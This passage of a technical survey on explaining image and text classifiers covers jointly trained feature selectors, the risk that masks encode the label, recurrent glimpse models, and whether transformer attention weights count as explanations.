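REAL-X selected the control feature for every input in all three datasets, while no other method selected it for more than 61.5% of inputs. In theory, the joint methods should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit k large enough to include the feature without penalty. The tradeoff is that REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than INVASE. The accuracies in the last two columns are so close that someone comparing accuracy alone could easily miss that a method had left out a feature every prediction depended on.

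Because the data had only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could also check the evaluator itself. They trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible sets of features and compared the results, which would be impossible for images. EVAL-X underestimated performance by at most 0.027 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Finally, they trained the methods to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, selecting squares of 16 × 16 pixels. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, which is close to chance because about half the patients had the condition. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart, which doctors measure to make this diagnosis. The ranking is good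 evidence that people can use the selections, though a network could also rely on real evidence that a radiologist wouldn't recognise.

### Filling hidden features with plausible values

Training on random masks makes the predictor's task much harder, because the number of possible masks doubles with every feature. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) add in *Explainability as statistical inference* that filling masked features with a fixed value is also a problem, because the ideal predictor can change abruptly when a feature takes that value, and neural networks approximate abrupt changes poorly. If the predictor is wrong about what the visible features imply, the selector learns from those errors.

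They propose replacing hidden features with random values that are plausible given the visible ones, repeating this several times and averaging the predictions:

p(y | x, s) = average of f(y | visible features, fill) over fills drawn from p(hidden | visible)

Multiple imputation, a standard technique for missing data, might replace a hidden patch of sky with another patch of sky, so the predictor can no longer detect a hidden region by its blankness. The LEX framework includes L2X, INVASE and REAL-X as special cases that fill hidden features with zero, so the fill can be changed while everything else stays the same.

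One experiment varied the constant fill from −10 to 9 on a synthetic dataset. Both joint training and REAL-X's separate training selected the right features less often when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1, which contains most of the data. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a value that never occurs in the data, although their experiments used zero.

In a harder test, Senetaire and colleagues placed a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. About 10% of the pixels are part of the digit's strokes. When the selector had to show roughly that share, it selected fewer pixels from the clothing panel with multiple imputation than with either kind of constant fill, and accuracy was similar to that of a network given the full picture. They interpret pixels in the wrong panel as a sign that the predictor is using the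 mask. Some of these pixels could also be harmless, because the selector had to show a fixed share and may have had some left over.

The advantage didn't carry over to photographs of faces. When the task was to decide whether a person was smiling, and pixels around the mouth counted as correct, multiple imputation did about as well as a constant fill.

Ellinson and colleagues propose Hide&Seek, which uses random fills to prevent leakage during joint training. Its mask is soft, so each feature becomes a blend of its real value and a random one. They argue that leakage is impossible if the masked inputs follow the same distribution as real ones, because the predictor then can't distinguish original values from replacements. For hard masks, they say that drawing each fill from its distribution given the visible features guarantees this match. Such draws are difficult, so in practice they draw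 each feature's fill separately from that feature's values in the data. The predictor could still detect unnatural combinations, but it would first have to learn which combinations are natural. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features.

Even perfect fills don't rule out every code, because the selector can bias what the predictor receives. Take two independent coin tosses, with the result of the first as the label. The selector never shows the first toss, so a fresh toss always replaces it. It shows the second only when the two agree, and otherwise a fresh toss replaces that one too. The predictor receives two tosses, with nothing to mark which are replacements. The second toss matches the label 75% of the time, because it always matches when shown and matches half the time when replaced. The explanation would then consist only of the second toss,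 which is irrelevant to the label. Showing the first toss half the time would work equally well, so training doesn't favor the trick in this example. It could do so when the label depends on many features at once, because the trick might then need fewer features to reach the same accuracy.

The soft mask also departs from the guarantee. If a real value and its random replacement are independent and have the same variance, an even blend of the two has half that variance, so even a single blended feature doesn't follow its original distribution.

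### Networks that output a sufficient reason

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use one network for both jobs, with a second pass that keeps only the selected features. To make the selection, the network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1 and keeps those that score at least 0.5. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss

The faithfulness loss penalises a change of class in the second pass, and the size loss is the sum of the scores. One reason to train a network to select features is speed. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for a trained ReLU network is NP-complete even when the remaining features are replaced with fixed values, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their network selected features from an ImageNet photograph in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while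 Carter and colleagues' search took more than four minutes.

The size of the selection depended strongly on what replaced the hidden pixels. These are the results on MNIST, where faithfulness is the share of test images whose class stayed the same:

| Replacement for hidden pixels | Pixels kept | Faithfulness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 points |
| Uniform random values | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 points |
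| Worst values within 0.12 of the original | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 points |

The last row is a weaker result than it seems, because sets found this way depend as much on how well the network resists small changes as on where the evidence is. Each hidden pixel can change by only 0.12, so most of the picture remains recognisable to the network. If no such change could alter a network's prediction, its smallest sufficient set would be empty. On ImageNet, the same kind of training kept 0.46% of each photograph with a faithfulness of 80.88%, but lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

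When uniform random values replace the unselected pixels, the selection averages about five pixels. A person can seldom identify a digit from five pixels, so the network may be encoding the digit in its choice of pixels, although the noise in the other 779 would make such a code hard to read. An independent evaluator could settle the question, but the faithfulness score can't, because it uses the same network that learned to make the selection.

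On film reviews, the network kept 29% of the words when a mask token replaced the rest, and 50% when random words replaced them. The 50% may result partly from how the network was trained. Bassan and colleagues found on MNIST that the selection stays at 50% when the size loss has almost no weight, because the scores start randomly above or below the threshold.

Selectors can also train without labels. In *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks*, Corcuera, Eiras-Franco and Cancela (2025) put a selector in front of a network that sorts photographs into groups. Keeping a quarter of the pixels raised the share of correctly grouped images from 74.5% to 78.6% on pictures of dogs, but keeping a tenth lowered it from 94.3% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10. Corcuera and colleagues suggest that removing the background helps. Because the two networks trained together, the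 outline of the selected pixels could also have helped.

### Spatial Attention Noise Masking

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) argue in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* that, with joint training, the visible regions of the masked image are causally sufficient for the classifier's prediction because the classifier receives only that image.

Their mask generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to capture context and then enlarges it again to recover detail. The result is a soft mask, and random noise with the same overall mean and standard deviation as the photograph replaces whatever the mask removes. A ResNet-18 then classifies the masked image and, in a separate pass, the original. Both networks train together on the sum of five equally weighted losses:

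- **Masked classification:** the usual classification loss on the masked image.
- **Unmasked classification:** the same loss on the original image.
- **Sparsity:** the KL divergence between a beta distribution fitted to the mask values and a target beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5.
- **Smoothness:** the total variation of the mask.
- **Consistency:** the mean squared difference between the classifier's internal summaries, or embeddings, of the two images.

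The sparsity loss is unusual in that it uses a target distribution favouring mask values near 0 and 1. A simple penalty on the sum of the values could be satisfied by dimming the whole picture evenly. The target distribution has a mean of about 0.29, and its formula places nearly 40% of the values between 0.1 and 0.9, so a mask that matches it is still far from a hard mask.

The table compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with the jointly trained one. The last three rows are medical images.

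| Data | Ordinary network | Joint network, original images | Joint network, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Masking reduces performance only slightly except on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels. The ultrasound result is less informative than the others because masking the black border of the scans was largely enough to satisfy the sparsity loss, and the masks often kept the whole central area.

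To test whether the masks help with misleading backgrounds, Formby and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto ten scenes, such as a beach, a desert and a city. The ordinary network was 57.2% accurate. The joint network was 57.3% accurate without the mask and 60.0% with it, so the gain came from the mask. For example, the ordinary network classified a jay on a beach as a sea lion, while the joint network with the mask classified it correctly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, accuracy was 2.0% for the ordinary network and 2.1% with masking, a difference of about eight images out of 7,500.

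They also removed the losses one at a time on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the area under the insertion curve, which plots the classifier's confidence as pixels are added to pure noise in order of their mask values.

| Losses used | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, masked images | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 73.8% | 67.2% | 61.1 |
| Without sparsity | 74.9% | 74.9% | 27.4 |
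| Without smoothness | 74.6% | 67.3% | 58.9 |
| Without consistency | 73.0% | 65.3% | 59.2 |
| Without masked classification | 72.6% | 61.3% | 58.6 |
| Classification losses only | 75.0% | 75.0% | 27.8 |

Without the sparsity loss, the masks became almost uniformly white and did not single out any features. Both accuracies were slightly higher without the smoothness loss, although Formby and colleagues write that it improves accuracy. The consistency loss did help, and matching the embeddings was enough for 61.3% accuracy even without labels for the masked images.

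### Are the visible regions really sufficient?

The classifier receives only the masked image, so the masked image as a whole is sufficient for its prediction. But that image includes the shape of the mask. The noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph and presumably unrelated in the noise, so a network can easily detect the boundary between them. By Ellinson and colleagues' reasoning, a fill that the predictor can recognise does not prevent the mask from carrying a code.

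The smoothness and sparsity losses rule out a one-pixel code but allow others. If we divide an image into 16 large blocks and show five of them, 31% of the image is visible, which is close to the target mean. There are 4,368 such patterns, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a different one. A mask could also trace the outline of the object, and the classifier could recognise a gull by its silhouette without using its plumage.

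Training on unmasked images doesn't prevent this. The noise distinguishes the two kinds of input, so one network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from their contents and noisy ones partly from the pattern of the noise. Sharing weights between the two tasks may make a code harder to learn, but the loss on unmasked images doesn't penalize using one.

The mask generator processes the whole image, so the mask can also carry information about the image's embedding, the network's internal summary of it. This makes matching the embeddings of the masked and original images less demanding than it sounds. Suppose the embedding is a single number that averages 10 for waterbirds and −10 for landbirds, with a variance of 1 within each class. If the masked image conveyed nothing, the best guess would be 0, with a mean squared error of about 101. A mask that encoded only the class would reduce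 the error to about 1, so the consistency loss would reward that encoding. Training could reduce the remaining error by making the embeddings within each class more alike, because the loss compares two outputs of the same changing network.

Information about the hidden regions can also reach the classifier without any code. The mean and standard deviation of the noise come from the whole photograph, so they reveal its overall brightness and contrast. A low mask value also leaves a faint copy of the picture. For example, a hidden area of 32 × 32 pixels might be one standard deviation brighter than average and have a mask value of 0.1 throughout. Averaged over the area, the remaining signal is about 3.6 times as large as the noise, so a network could still detect the bright area.

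None of this proves that the trained networks use a code. The published masks mostly cover the object and overlap with the regions that other methods highlight. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is almost 7 points lower with masking than without, and an efficient code could have closed much of that gap. The results with swapped backgrounds also suggest that the system relies on the object. However, both networks were tested together, so a generator that recognised the jay could have passed on its class through the mask.

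Formby and colleagues propose comparing the masked and unmasked predictions, and treat agreement as strong causal evidence that the visible regions are sufficient. But a mask that encodes the class would also make the two predictions agree. Formby and colleagues acknowledge that the masks don't show everything that contributed to a decision, but they don't consider that the mask's shape might contribute.

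Two experiments could test their claim that the visible pixels are enough. One would keep each mask but replace the visible part of the photograph with pixels from an image of another class. If the classifier still chose the original class, the prediction would depend on the mask's shape. The other would follow EVAL-X and train a separate classifier on photographs with random smooth masks and the same kind of noise, then test it on the generator's masks. Similar accuracy from a classifier that had never trained with the generator would be much better evidence for the claim.

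## Models that examine an image in several steps

Recurrent attention models process an image as a series of small crops, called glimpses. After each glimpse, the model updates an internal memory and uses it to choose the location of the next one. After several steps, it classifies the image from the memory. The model never processes the whole image at full resolution, which reduces the risk that a selector will encode the class in its choice of which regions to show.

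### The recurrent attention model

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, set out the basic design. Each step t has four parts:

1. The model cuts several square patches from the image x, all centred on the location lₜ₋₁. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before, and the model shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. The result, ρ(x, lₜ₋₁), is sharp in the middle and coarse towards the edges.
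2. A small network combines the glimpse with its location: gₜ = G(ρ(x, lₜ₋₁), lₜ₋₁).
3. The memory h combines its previous state with the new glimpse: hₜ = ReLU(W₁hₜ₋₁ + W₂gₜ + b).
4. The model draws the next location, lₜ, from a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Its mean is a linear function of hₜ.

After the last step, a softmax classifier turns the memory into class probabilities.

The training labels give the correct class but not the best places for the glimpses. Ordinary backpropagation can't supply this information, because neither the crop nor the random draw provides a usable gradient for the location. Mnih and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The reward R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the REINFORCE rule changes the location network's weights in the direction

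Σₜ (R − vₜ) · ∇ log p(lₜ | hₜ)

where vₜ is the reward expected at that step. Suppose the network proposes a horizontal position of 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the random draw gives 0.25. The gradient of log p with respect to the proposal is 0.05/0.1² = 5. With an expected reward of 0.6, a correct answer gives 0.4 × 5 = 2, which moves the proposal towards 0.25. A wrong answer gives −0.6 × 5 = −3, which moves it away. The rest of the model trains on the correct label in the usual way.

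On 28 × 28 handwritten digits, one random glimpse of 8 × 8 pixels gave an error rate of 42.85%. Six glimpses reduced this to 1.29%, about the same as an ordinary network given the whole digit. Mnih and colleagues then placed digits at random in larger images and added fragments of other digits as clutter:

| Images | Convolutional network, error | Eight glimpses, error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60, no clutter | 2.31% | about 1.9% |
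| 60 × 60, four fragments | 7.83% | 5.23% |
| 100 × 100, eight fragments | 16.51% | 10.83% |

The glimpses cut the error by about a fifth without clutter and by a third with it. The model excludes some clutter from its glimpses, as Mnih and colleagues suggest, but it blurs much of it instead. The widest patch in the last experiment covered 96 × 96 pixels, nearly the whole image, and shrank an 8 × 8 fragment to about one pixel. The convolutional network was also a weak baseline, with a single convolutional layer.

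Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, gave their model a low-resolution view of the whole image to help it choose where to look first. They found that this created a shortcut, because classifying from the overview was easier than combining glimpses. They therefore used two layers of memory. The overview sets the starting state of the upper layer, which chooses locations, while the classifier uses only the lower layer.

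On photographs of house numbers, Ba and colleagues' best system had an error rate of 3.9%, compared with 3.96% for the best convolutional network. It combined two models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. A single model with one pass had an error rate of 5.1%. On larger, less tightly cropped images, the combined system had an error rate of 4.46% after further training, against 5.60% for a convolutional network, and used about a quarter of the computation. They also ran the model once, cropped a box around the path of its glimpses, and ran it again on the crop. This gave an error rate of 5.0% on the larger images without any training on them.

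*Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Sermanet, Frome and Real, 2014) extended the approach to photographs of dog breeds by using a stronger, pre-trained visual network. Its model was more accurate than GoogLeNet, and it could distinguish breeds moderately well from a coarse overview and a few narrow glimpses of faces and fur.

### Classifying, cropping and classifying again

Later models use a standard image classifier at every step. In *Look Closer to See Better*, Fu, Zheng and Mei (2017) crop the most useful region, enlarge it and classify it again. They report relative accuracy gains of 3.3% to 3.8% on birds, dogs and cars. The method doesn't save computation, because it processes the whole image at full resolution and then enlarges each crop to the same size.

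Tan, Dong and Ma (2021), in *Multi-Glimpse Network*, start with a small copy of the image instead, reduced from 224 × 224 to 96 × 96 pixels. Each later glimpse has the same number of pixels but covers a region between 20% and 50% as wide as the image. They avoid reinforcement learning by making the crop differentiable. If (u, v) is a position in the glimpse, its value comes from the position

(s·u + a, s·v + b)

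in the image, where s sets the size of the region and a and b set its centre. This position usually falls between pixels, so the model takes a weighted average of the four nearest. A small change in s, a or b then changes the glimpse smoothly, and backpropagation can adjust all three. However, the gradient depends only on pixels near the current sampling points, so it can't directly show that a distant region would be better.

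*Glance and Focus Networks for Dynamic Visual Recognition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returns to reinforcement learning so that training can explore the whole image. The model also starts with a 96 × 96 copy, the "glance", and then takes crops at full resolution. It stops as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, so easy images may need no crops at all. The first version of the reward was the increase in the correct class's probability after each crop. For some images almost any crop raises that probability, so almost every choice is rewarded. The improved version therefore subtracts the probability that a random crop would have given.

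| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, several steps | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 80.24% | 81.46% | 1.82 → 1.34 |
| Tan and colleagues, ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 82.56% | 84.22% | 4.10 → 3.17 |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | – | same | 4.11 → 2.16 |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-18, traffic signs | 89.47% | 91.50% | 44.7 → 2.8 |

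The glance-and-focus method is also faster on real devices. On an iPhone, it cut the time a network designed for phones needed per image from 16.3 milliseconds to 12.7 at the same accuracy.

How much the choice of location matters depends on the images. Huang and colleagues compared their learned locations with a fixed order and with random crops on ImageNet, always after the same kind of glance:

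| Locations | Glance only | After one crop | After four crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 68.85% | 73.71% | 75.93% |
| Centre, then corners | 69.06% | 72.94% | 75.12% |
| Random | 69.47% | 72.32% | 74.46% |

On ImageNet, random crops raised accuracy by five points and learned ones by seven, so most of the gain came from extra detail anywhere in the photograph. This is unsurprising, because the object is usually near the centre and four crops could cover up to 73% of the image. The traffic signs are small and appear in road scenes of 960 × 1,280 pixels, where one crop covers 3% of the image. Random crops gave 68.97% accuracy there, more than 22 points below the learned locations.

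*Focus Longer to See Better* (Shroff, Chen and colleagues, 2020) has a similar name to these methods, but it summarises a single crop as 512 numbers and feeds the same numbers into a recurrent network ten times. A final layer computes a weighted average of the ten outputs. Combined with a network for the whole image, this raised accuracy from 77.8% to 79.6% on birds and from 77.2% to 78.7% on dogs. Adding the crop without the recurrent steps left accuracy on birds at 77.79%, so the gain came from the extra processing.

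The Grad-CAM maps of Shroff and colleagues become narrower over the steps, but this is weak evidence for their interpretation that the network progresses from coarse regions to fine details. No new pixels enter after the first step, and the 512 numbers are averages over the whole crop. The accuracy of individual steps is also almost flat, at 78.90% for the first, 79.23% for the third and 79.04% for the tenth.

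### Are these models more robust?

Tan and colleagues tested their networks on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather and digital processing. Across four architectures, two glimpses raised average accuracy by 4.76 points and used 36.9% of the computation. More than half of this gain came from the first glimpse, which is just the reduced copy of the whole image. With ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 46.21% to 50.56% with one glimpse, 52.77% with two and 53.23% with three.

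The first glimpse helped with noise, blur and pixelation, which shrinking an image partly hides, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy in fog from 62% to 50%. This pattern suggests that much of the robustness comes from the lower resolution, although training on several glimpses may also have helped.

The results for adversarial examples look more dramatic. After four steps of a standard attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 7.6% accurate and the multi-glimpse version 44.2%. After 300 steps, the multi-glimpse version had fallen to 10.86%. Tan and colleagues suggest that combining several predictions may explain the advantage. The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. To keep training stable, Tan and colleagues multiply the gradient that reaches the location network by 0.01 or 0.02. If the attack used the same reduced gradient, it would have done little to fool the network by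 moving its crops.

### Saccades from a vision transformer's attention

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, choose locations without training a location network. They take their name from saccades, the quick eye movements that people make when examining a scene. Their model is DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and the method has four steps:

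1. DINO processes the whole 224 × 224 image. Its last layer gives an attention score to each of 196 patches, and the method keeps the highest score from any of the layer's attention heads.
2. The patch with the highest score becomes the centre of a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 patches.
3. The method blocks that square from being chosen as a centre again and repeats the selection until it has ten squares.
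4. DINO processes the image again after each selection, receiving only the patches revealed so far, and a ready-made classifier predicts the class.

Ten squares of 3 × 3 patches can reveal at most 46% of the image. Accuracy rose much faster with attention-guided squares than with random ones, especially in the first few steps, even though the attention-guided squares overlapped more and so revealed less of the image. The model recovered most of its full-image accuracy from less than half the pixels, but its average accuracy never quite reached the full-image level.

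The design gives good evidence that the revealed patches contain useful information. The second pass never receives the hidden patches, so their contents can't mix into the visible ones. Neither DINO nor the classifier trained on these selections, so they could not have learned a code based on which patches were visible. The locations also worked for another network, a ResNet-50 that received only the first 48 × 48 square. Its accuracy was higher with DINO's choice than with a central square, a random one, or squares from two models of visual saliency. One of those models predicts human gaze better than DINO does, so the locations' usefulness did not come from resembling human attention. These results don't settle whether attention maps reliably explain predictions, which the next section discusses.

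The method currently takes more computation than ordinary classification because it needs one pass to choose the squares and another to classify. Using only the early layers or a smaller image for the first pass may reduce this. Attention from the first layer was worse than random, but the maps became much more useful after the third layer, and a 128 × 128 copy of the image worked almost as well as the full version.

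The model's score exceeds its full-image accuracy if an image counts as correct when any of the ten predictions is right. This is weak evidence that partial images are better than whole ones, because ten attempts give the model more chances and a user would need the correct label to know which prediction to accept. When the model recognised an image only from partial views, it was usually right at just a few of the ten steps. Dallain and colleagues accept that using this advantage would require a good rule for when to stop.

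### How this differs from repeated masking

Glimpse models and Lee and Chang's repeated attribution masks both use one result to decide what the network receives next. Their accuracy figures mean very different things because Lee and Chang make each test mask from the correct label. A glimpse model may use labels for its rewards during training, but at test time it chooses locations from the image alone. According to Jethani and colleagues' second lemma, these choices can't leak the label on average. The glimpse model's accuracy is therefore what a user could expect on similar unlabelled photographs.

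Repeated masking can only weaken features, whereas a glimpse model can gain information because it returns to the original image at every step. A later crop can include a traffic sign that the first one missed, or make a sign readable that was only a few blurred pixels in the overview.

Rising accuracy over several glimpses isn't evidence that a model has filtered out irrelevant features, because accuracy should rise simply from receiving more pixels, as it did with random crops on ImageNet. A better test is to compare the final accuracy with that of a network given the whole image at full resolution. The traffic-sign model was about two percentage points more accurate than such a network, which suggests that ignoring most of the road scene helped. But the difference is only about 14 test images, and the model also had a second image network and several chances to process the scene.

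### What the crops explain

A sequence of crops is not a reliable list of the evidence behind a prediction, most obviously because the model sees the whole image first. The glance-and-focus model classified 68.85% of ImageNet photographs correctly from the low-resolution copy alone. For many images, the later crops may therefore add confidence to an answer the model had already reached. Dallain and colleagues cite a similar finding that coarse surroundings contributed most to the accuracy of FoveaTer, an earlier transformer that combines them with a sharp central region.

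Keeping the overview away from the classifier, as Ba and colleagues did, doesn't completely solve the problem. Their model combines each glimpse with its location before passing it to the lower memory layer. The overview influences the locations, and the classifier receives information about them, so the sequence of locations could encode the class.

This possibility matters more in medicine. In *NEURO-DRAM*, Wood, Cole and Booth (2019) adapted the model to detect Alzheimer's disease in three-dimensional brain scans. They gave the upper memory layer each patient's clinical data, including cognitive test scores, instead of an overview. They present the model's path through the scan as a natural explanation, and the path included regions that radiologists associate with the disease.

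Wood and colleagues say that the classifier can't base its decision on the clinical data, because no gradient flows between the two parts. But the network that processes the clinical data is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct diagnoses and doesn't need that gradient. The model could learn to start on the left of the scan for patients with poor test scores and on the right for the others, and the classifier could then use the location to make the diagnosis. As with Formby and colleagues' masks, one could test this by keeping the path and replacing the contents of the glimpses with those from another patient's scan.

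The glance-and-focus model is less open to this objection. Its classifier receives features from each crop but not the crop's coordinates, and it first trains on random crops. The location network then learns to choose crops for this fixed classifier, much as REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor trained only on random masks. After these two stages, accuracy with four crops was 75.36%. Training the classifier further on the chosen crops raised it to 75.93%, so at most about half a point could have come from the classifier adapting to the location network's choices. The crops' contents must therefore account for most of the improvement over the glance, although the final prediction still combines them with the overview.

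## Attention weights and attention masks in transformers

Dallain and colleagues used a transformer's attention to choose image patches, then tested the choice by classifying the image again from those patches alone. People more often skip this test and treat the attention weights as the explanation.

In self-attention, the network computes three lists of numbers from each token i: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens and uses the results to average their values:

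a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d), and output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

Here d is the length of each key. Every layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and a skip connection adds the result to the token's previous vector. Many vision transformers have an extra class token that collects information from the patches for the final decision. The usual attention map shows this token's attention weights in the last layer.

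### Why a high weight need not mean influence

The weight a_ij applies to token j's representation in that layer, which may differ a lot from the original patch. After one layer, the token at a patch of lake can contain information about the mallard. If the class token gives that lake token a high weight, the class token may be receiving information about the mallard. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing in text transformers and found a lot of it, although most tokens could still be matched to their original words.

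The attention weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 contributed by a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites a study in which frequent words with higher weights tended to have smaller value vectors, which partly cancelled out the higher weights.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when there are more tokens than numbers in a head's value vector. This applies to a common vision transformer, which has 196 patches and 64 numbers per head. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant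 Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof doesn't account for how the network computes its weights from queries and keys. Short keys limit which alternative weights the network can produce.

### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention concerns an older design with a single attention layer. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. Attention then averages the hidden states, and a final layer classifies the average.

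Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ for the LSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes. Ranking words by the effect of removing each one gave similarly low agreement with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the average τ with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suggest that the LSTM is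 the problem because each hidden state can contain information about every word, while an attention heatmap assigns that state's weight to just one.

The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. The test also included a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For many texts, the difference between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital notes from which the model identified the patient as diabetic. In these notes, a few words are decisive, and moving the attention away from them changed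 the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the low correlations but reject the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

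"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One test made all the weights equal, which lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, with a maximum of 1) from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. The paper concluded that the news data can't be used to settle the dispute because the model hardly needs attention there. Another test retrained the model from eight random starts to measure how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. On patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

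They then trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible:

loss = difference in predictions − λ · KL(new attention ‖ original attention)

This worked on all four remaining datasets. For film reviews, the adversary matched the original's F1 score even when its attention was almost as different from the original's as possible. So one trained model can make nearly the same predictions as another with very different attention. However, changing the attention affected predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

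The last test gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. It trained and ran with these weights fixed:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
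| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter take the third row as evidence that ordinary attention captures something real about the importance of words. However, the weights are a soft mask that the LSTM computed from the whole text. The simple network may therefore have done well partly because the weights encoded the LSTM's prediction, as with the jointly trained selectors described earlier.

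The last row is also weaker evidence than it seems. On full film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original, but the simple network performed poorly with the adversary's weights. A likely reason is that the adversary's LSTM moved the useful information into the hidden states of other words, where a network without context couldn't use it. The weights could then be accurate about which hidden states the adversary used but misleading about which words mattered. For diabetes, the adversary chosen for this test had an F1 score of 0.690, lower than the original's.

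Later experiments support parts of both positions. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to keep attention away from a chosen set of words, and people found the resulting attention maps more believable than those from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. It also describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith often had to set many of the highest weights to zero before the prediction changed. By contrast, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the adversarial training but could not get clearly different attention for question answering or sentence inference, so how freely attention can vary depends on the task.

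Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether users want the explanation to be plausible or faithful. A plausible explanation isn't enough for filtering an input, because a mask made from attention could remove a word or patch whose information reached the classifier through a neighbour.

### Following attention through the layers

A transformer mixes tokens by attention in every layer, so we can try to trace the mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose doing this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers, a method they call attention rollout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which A_l is the average over the heads of layer l and the identity matrix I represents the skip connection:

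rollout = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁, where Ã_l = 0.5·A_l + 0.5·I

Suppose a network has two layers. In the first, patch p attends only to patch q, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to p. The last layer's attention map shows only p. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token and 0.25 to p and q each, because half of p's vector came from q.

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from each input token to the output. Scores from both methods agreed with gradients and with the effect of removing tokens better than raw attention did.

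Rollout still describes only the paths between tokens. It ignores the values and the nonlinear layers between attention steps, and it always assigns half the weight to the skip connection, however much the attention layer contributes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout because it uses the same attention matrices that produced the prediction. Rollout records those weights directly, but a path with high attention weights may carry little information that affects the class score. Rollout also gives the same map for every class.

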